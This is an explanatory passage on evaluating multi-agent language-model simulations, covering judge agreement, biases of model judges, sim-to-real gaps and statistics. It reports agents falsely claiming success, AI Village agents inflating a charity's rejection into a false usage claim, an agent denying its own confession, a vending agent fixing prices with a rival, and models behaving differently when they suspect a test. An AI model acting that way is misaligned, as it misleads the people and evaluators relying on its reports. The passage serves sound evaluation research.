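The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges give the same label, but this can look high by luck. Suppose a person and a model each decide whether the agent reached its goal in 100 negotiations:

| | Model: success | Model: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: success** | 75 | 5 |
| **Person: failure** | 15 | 5 |

They agree in 80 cases. But the person says "success" 80% of the time and the model 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if they chose their labels independently. Both would say "success" in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and "failure" in 2% (0.2 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieve:

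κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value fits the table, where the model caught only 5 of the 20 failures the person found.

Kappa can be higher even when raw agreement is lower. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had two NLP researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, but they would have agreed on only about 35% by chance, so kappa was 0.48. The crowdworkers in SOTOPIA had a similar value, 0.50, on Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing raters would use every option equally often. When people agree only moderately, a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

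Kappa measures agreement between judges, so it can't detect a mistake they share. If two model judges both mark every confident report as true, their kappa could be 1 even though both are wrong about the café's chairs.

### What sways a model judge

Model judges tend to favour answers from their own family of models. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements by having Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models judge one another's answers. No model judged its own answers. The researchers compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three, because a Qwen judge, for example, might prefer Qwen's answers simply because they were the best. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

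Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for their own family's text. They found that text about twice as predictable, word for word, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges also gave their own families higher scores than quality justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In both studies the judges scored single answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for long transcripts of agents at work.

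The order of the answers had a larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice 55.4% of the time, and Gemma did so 78.8% of the time. A judge that picked at random would change its choice half the time, so these judges were often choosing an answer by its position.

Confident language can also mislead a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that, like the café's agent, report success when the database shows they failed. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs of a customer-service benchmark, and in 616 of those failures they falsely claimed to have done the job. GPT-5.2 did this in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

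Advani then asked five model judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to tell these false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the probability that it would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges rated a run as more complete when the agent used words such as "successfully", regardless of what the database showed. They also tended to trust agents that falsely claimed success more than agents that admitted failure, so a developer who used such a judge to choose agents would be selecting for false claims.

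A simple program that counts words and phrases did better, scoring about 0.83 on new tasks. But its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa, so it would need new examples for each kind of work.

Agreeable talk might have a similar effect on judges, though Advani did not test it. Agents produce a lot of it. Park and colleagues found that the agent Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event that didn't suit her character. To test the effect on judges, an experimenter could rewrite a negotiation so that one agent is curt, keep the terms of the deal the same, and see whether the judge's score for achieving the goal changes.

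Tests of judges can mislead too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It could not have detected the faults, because it had received exactly the same text for the clean runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of clean runs that the judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags, which gives zero here. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of the 100 clean runs.

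Checking step by step barely helped Advani's judges. This result may differ from Mohammadi's because Mohammadi inserted a single error into an otherwise correct run, where it should stand out, whereas Advani's agents made their own mistakes.

### When the judge also runs the world

A game master's mistake is harder to undo than a judge's, because the game master's ruling becomes part of the world, while another judge can rescore a misread transcript. Suppose a language model is the game master for the chair negotiation. It reads the agent's report that the chairs will come on Friday, overlooks the order form, and narrates a van arriving on Friday morning. The café opens with enough seats, and a check of the final state finds 20 chairs delivered on time and counts the agent's failure as a success.

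If the game master model also computes the score, its scores are likely to have the same weaknesses as its rulings. Confident wording could influence both, and a game master biased towards text from its own model family might let that family's plans succeed more often. Rescoring the transcript won't fix this, so the experimenter has to rerun the episode with a different game master. A game master that gets 5% of its rulings wrong will make at least one error in 64% of episodes with 20 rulings, assuming the errors are independent.

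Designers can avoid some of these errors by keeping dates and stock in code, as Concordia allows. Smallville's code tracked where everyone was, so the number of party guests didn't depend on a model's ruling. Code has gaps too, and Smallville's let some agents into shops after closing time. But such gaps are easier to find and fix, because the same action always has the same effect.

Experimenters can also test a game master before using it. They could give it the same situation and attempted action many times, varying only how confident the wording is, and compare its rulings with people's.

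### Consent and reasoning in two recent studies

Both *Worse Together* and EAST, the word-matching game, use code to score outcomes and models to interpret behaviour. *Worse Together* used Claude models to judge consent and made-up claims, and did not validate either judge against human judgements.

Claude agents did best on consent, and family preference may be part of the reason. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Opus 5 agents never interfered without consent and GPT and Qwen agents often did. However, Awuni and colleagues measured this preference on a different task, so their result is only a rough guide. Having people label a sample of the cases would give a much better answer.

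In EAST, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the players' reasoning using ten examples the researchers had labelled together. Rocca and colleagues say the labels looked highly reliable on inspection, but they left formal measures of agreement to later work. The judge found consistently coherent reasoning only in Gemini 3.1 Pro itself and Gemma 4 31B, both made by Google. Gemini's strong results in the game support its rating, and the judge found incoherent reasoning in smaller Google models, but the result would be more convincing with a judge from another model family.

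### Watching agents for weeks

A rubric covers only what its designer thought to include, so some researchers watch agents for long periods without one. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the AI Village as an outside observer. The research group AI Digest started the Village with four agents working two hours a day, and it grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents share a group chat and documents, and pursue each goal for one to three weeks.

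For one goal, reducing global poverty, the agents built a website for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential recipients. Code that counted emails would have shown progress, and a judge reading the final message would have seen only a confident claim. Tracing the claim back to the rejection shows that it was false.

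In another case, the agents played a game in which some of them were secret saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied saying it. Claude Opus 4.6 presented the timestamped logs, but other agents began to doubt the logs, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. An evaluator who relied on the agents' accounts or their consensus would have got the wrong answer.

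However, Kozobarich acknowledges that the Village "isn’t a controlled experiment", and nobody can repeat these weeks with one thing changed. The models and goals varied over time, and the organisers sometimes stepped in, for example by adding automatic reminders for idle agents. Kozobarich also chose which episodes to describe, so readers can't tell how often such failures happen or whether some models are more prone to them than others.

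Observation is still a good source of hypotheses for experiments. Kozobarich describes a separate study in which researchers exposed agents to group discussions containing persuasive but false evidence and then tested their memories. The agents had adopted the false claims, much as the Village's agents had come to doubt an accurate log. Observers can also make their work easier to check by publishing the logs and having two people label the same days independently, so that they can report the agreement between the labels as a kappa.

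## Do results from text environments hold elsewhere?

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, in which language models play the customers. Agents could outperform people there, but an agent that ran a real shop at Anthropic did much worse, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the real world is more complex, but attributed most of the gap to the human customers, who created "strange scenarios".

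How much such a gap matters depends on what someone wants to predict. A simulation might overstate every agent's profit by half and still rank the agents correctly, which is enough for a developer choosing between them. Or it might rank them wrongly but still correctly predict that a new rule would help. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) suggests checking rankings by running the simulation on systems whose real-world ranking is known, then correlating the two rankings.

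Any of these predictions can fail if the simulation rewards behaviour that the real setting doesn't, if simulated partners respond differently from real ones, or if the agent acts differently because it infers that nothing is at stake.

### Success that belongs to one simulation

Smith and colleagues caution that overfitting, rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate, may explain the low final scores in the Concordia Contest, since several entrants had done much better on the public scenarios. The final scenarios may also have been harder, because only they included uncooperative partners. Running an untuned agent on both sets would help separate the two explanations, because its score would fall only if the final scenarios were harder.

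New scenarios from the same simulator can't reveal a flaw that they all share. Suppose simulated customers never remember a late delivery. An agent trained with them could learn to win orders by promising impossible dates, and it would do well in every new scenario but not with real customers. *MiniCorp* (2026), which describes a simulated market for testing business agents, calls this "simulator overfitting" and notes that it can happen even when the agent isn't looking for a loophole. Rules that are realistic on their own can produce an unrealistic market together, so checking each rule separately isn't enough. *MiniCorp* recommends comparing the whole market's behaviour with several patterns from real markets.

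Knowledge from training can also inflate results, as it did in the belief tests. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) warns that when a simulation is meant to produce a historical event through the agents' interactions, the model may instead reproduce the event from its training data. WarAgent, one of the simulations the paper reviews, hides the names of the warring countries, and its developers also ran it with the names restored for comparison. A prisoner's dilemma is harder to disguise because its payoffs identify the game.

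### Agents that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore warns that the resulting scores can be too high or too low.

In a version of the vending simulation with competing machines, a Claude model agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at three dollars. It also raised its Kit Kat prices by 75% when another machine ran out. The model indicated it knew the market was a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It might have fixed prices in a real market too, so the episode doesn't show that this belief caused the behaviour.

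*SayDo* (2026) measured how often models voice the suspicion that they are being tested during hazardous robot-control tasks. In episodes with readable reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test 19% of the time when the task called for a single reply and 6% of the time when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

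If suspicion makes models more careful, simulations will make them look safer than they are. But the most blatantly dangerous requests may look more like tests and also be easier to refuse, which would produce the same pattern. Suspicion also didn't always change what a model did. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then poured the chemical anyway. Written reasoning is an incomplete measure of suspicion, since the GPT models rarely returned any. A stronger experiment would run each task twice, once with the signs of a test removed, and compare what the models do.

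### Simulated people

Many environments use language models to stand in for people. τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, uses them to simulate shoppers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that replaced the simulated shoppers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers were more polite and asked more questions than the real people. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the shoppers.

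Simulated shoppers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct these errors.

Groups of simulated people can be unrealistic in other ways. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), critical reviews find that language-model agents tend to converge on an "average persona", which removes much of the variety in a real population. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents were influenced more by earlier likes and dislikes than people are. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) says that studies often assume, without convincing evidence, that simulated populations reproduce the attitudes of the people they represent.

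This problem matters less when the real partners will also be language-model agents. In a test of how two coding agents share a project, neither agent has to resemble a human programmer, but both have to resemble the agents developers use, which may have different models, scaffolds and instructions.

### Twenty observations, not a thousand

A simulation with many agents produces a lot of data but much less independent evidence. Suppose an experimenter runs 20 episodes of a naming game, each with 50 agents, to test whether groups prefer the letter A to B. Every group reaches full agreement, 14 on A and 6 on B. The results list 1,000 agents, 700 of which chose A.

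The agents in each group influenced one another, so the experimenter has only 20 independent observations, one per group. The 95% confidence interval for A's share therefore runs from about 48% to 85%. Groups with no preference would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they prefer A. If the agents had chosen independently, the interval would run from about 67% to 73%, which would be overwhelming evidence of a preference.

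In less extreme cases, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations the data are worth:

*n* = *Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *m* is the number of agents in each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of agents in the same episode. In the naming game ρ is 1, so *n* is 20. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the 1,000 agents would be equivalent to about 169 independent ones. Doubling the number of agents per episode would raise this to about 183, while doubling the number of episodes would raise it to about 339. Since experimenters rarely know ρ in advance, the safest approach is to calculate one result per episode and compare those.

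In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) count each run of a simulated social network as one observation. Each run has 100 agents and they run each condition 30 times, so they have 30 observations per condition instead of 3,000.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Running one haggling scenario a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that scenario, but a claim about bargaining in general needs many different scenarios, and a claim about cooperation in general needs many different worlds. The Concordia Contest has five kinds of world, which is few for a claim about cooperation in general.

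### Few runs and few people

Running independent episodes takes a lot of computation. The number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 1,225 pairs for 50 agents to 4,950 for 100. Checking whether the design affects the result takes even more computation. With five design choices and three options each, testing all 243 combinations 30 times would take 7,290 runs.

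Larooij and Törnberg found that most of the 35 simulations they reviewed relied on a single run, and none included the analysis needed to show which settings affected the result. The scores on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page are a more careful example. Each is the average of five runs, and each run covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. But with five runs, a 95% confidence interval typically extends about 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the average, compared with about 0.4 for 30 runs. Five runs per model can therefore reliably separate two models only if they differ a great deal.

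Human baselines are often even more limited. ALEM's comes from a single session, and EAST has none. The Concordia Contest compared its entries only with another agent, so we can't tell how well people would have done in the same scenarios. CooperBench's pairs of human developers are a more useful baseline.

### Three criticisms of the field

Researchers have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that people working on language models are revisiting problems the older field has already addressed. In the older theory, an intelligent agent should respond to its surroundings, take the initiative and deal with other agents. Most language models learn to answer users, with little or no training in working with each other. Researchers in the older field also developed structured languages such as KQML, which mark whether a message gives information or makes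 a request, and they insisted on measurable objectives. La Malfa and colleagues surveyed more than 60 recent papers that mention emergent behaviour (group behaviour that the members don't show on their own) and found that only a few defined clear ways to measure it.

They also set out opposing views. One is that a central orchestrator is enough to coordinate complex systems, which may be true within one company's product but not when agents serve separate users. Another is that agents can communicate well enough in ordinary language. CooperBench partly supports this view, because many of its agents made clear promises and then broke them. A formal label would not have made the agents keep their promises, though it might have made the promises easier for software to check.

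A third reply is that researchers often discover emergent behaviour by watching, as biologists do with flocks of birds. Some recent work also measures it precisely. For example, De Marzo and colleagues used an equation from physics to predict when a group of agents will reach agreement, so the criticism applies to much of the literature but not all of it.

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to simulations with fixed worlds and tasks. In real societies, people renegotiate their values and form coalitions, and institutions sometimes break down. A simulation with preset goals leaves little room for this. Chen and colleagues want agents and environments to change each other, and agents to invent new tasks and norms. They regard unpredictability as a feature of a good simulation and predict that open-ended worlds will overtake fixed benchmarks within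 a decade.

Their position paper reports no experiments, but other studies support part of its argument. In the simulated Nepalese town, agents' relative wealth hardly changed in two weeks but changed noticeably over 26 weeks. Open-ended tasks also reveal whether agents know when to stop, which a fixed task with a clear finish could easily fail to show. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. In the AI Village, agents turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with time capsules, sensors and a dashboard.

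A fair comparison needs some part of the test to stay the same. If agents can rewrite their own tasks, a higher score may only mean that an agent chose an easier task. An open-ended simulation is also not necessarily realistic, since a simulated society can keep changing in ways that no real society would. Designers can instead revise a fixed test as they learn how it differs from reality. Vending-Bench 2, for example, draws on experience with real deployments and adds problems such as hostile suppliers and delays.

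Larooij and Törnberg raise a more basic objection, that researchers rarely show their simulations represent real societies. Of the 35 studies in their review, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or a language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the more rigorous studies often checked the wrong thing. For example, researchers might simulate social media to predict how a new feed algorithm will affect users, but check the simulation by comparing the style of its posts with real ones. The algorithm's effect is more likely to depend on who reacts to whom, and when.

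Larooij and Törnberg accept that this is partly excusable at an early, experimental stage, but progress since then looks slow. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) still finds that many studies present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) describes validation methods as "nascent".

The objection is weaker when researchers are testing agents rather than modelling people. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies of task completion from their review, and CooperBench can show that two agents broke a program without resembling a human society. It would need to resemble one only if someone used it to explain why human teams fail.

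For simulations that do make claims about people, Ye and colleagues propose first checking whether the result holds under changes that shouldn't matter. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they gave GPT-5.2 agents the same instructions as prose or as a bulleted list. The agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the game's history appeared made little difference.

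A check with DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by asking for light checks on exploratory work and the strictest checks on simulations that inform policy. These checks show only that a result is stable. If every version of a simulation portrays people as too agreeable, its results could be stable and still wrong.

### A social network of agents

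Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, lets researchers compare simulated societies with a live one. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. The agents wrote a lot but rarely conversed. Before their instructions were redesigned in March, they took part in about 13% of the threads they had started, compared with 30–40% for people on Reddit. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 30–60% on Reddit.

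The human figures come from separate, older studies, so the comparison is approximate. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) makes a better comparison by applying the same measures to matched communities on Moltbook and Reddit.

Moltbook's agents were less sociable than Smallville's, which may be because their scaffolds were very different. Smallville's agents had memories and plans, whereas Moltbook's typically ran through a checklist every 30 minutes and kept no memory between sessions. Moltbook therefore doesn't show how Smallville's agents would behave on a live network.

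Changes to Moltbook's instructions provide some evidence about causes. After the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Posting fell by 48% after the March redesign, which told agents not to post just because time had passed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while softer guidance has no effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The evidence for limits is reasonably strong and fits earlier simulations, in which rules enforced by software worked better than written ones. The evidence for explicit steps is weaker. The redesign made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only four days after the change, so a later effect is possible.

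On 25 February, Moltbook made two other changes at the same time. It introduced a maths puzzle for agents to solve before their posts appeared, and it relaxed its rules on following other agents. Daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, but nobody can tell from these figures which change was responsible. People also influence activity on the site. *MoltNet* (2026) cites an analysis which found that humans had started many of the site's viral episodes.

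The best argument for controlled worlds is that an experimenter could create many identical networks, introduce the puzzle in some and the relaxed rules in others, and compare the results. Nobody needs to understand a model's internal workings to run such an experiment, just as a drug trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows how. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that controlling the mix of partners in their tests makes it possible to attribute a result to the tested agent. Field data can then show whether the same effect appears among real users.

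### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined a controlled comparison with real people and possessions. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them without further instructions. The same people and goods appeared in four parallel markets. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the markets, while in the other two each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

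Across the four markets, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. Anthropic notes that larger models also had an advantage in an earlier study of negotiating agents.

Another earlier result did not clearly carry over. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that how people instruct their agents affects how well the agents negotiate. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a sale or on the price, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A small effect could still exist, and a market among colleagues may leave less room for hard bargaining than one between strangers.

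The price estimates draw on 782 agreed trades, but from only four markets with the same 69 people. Anthropic's analysis accounts for one seller's trades being related, but not fully for different sellers competing for the same buyer's money, so the estimates may be less certain than they appear. The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets, whose trades nobody carried out.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. An evaluator who looked only at user ratings would have missed the clear difference in prices.

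Real users also know things that a simulation may leave out. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. A simulated market that scored purchases against a list of each person's tastes could have counted this purchase as an excellent match.
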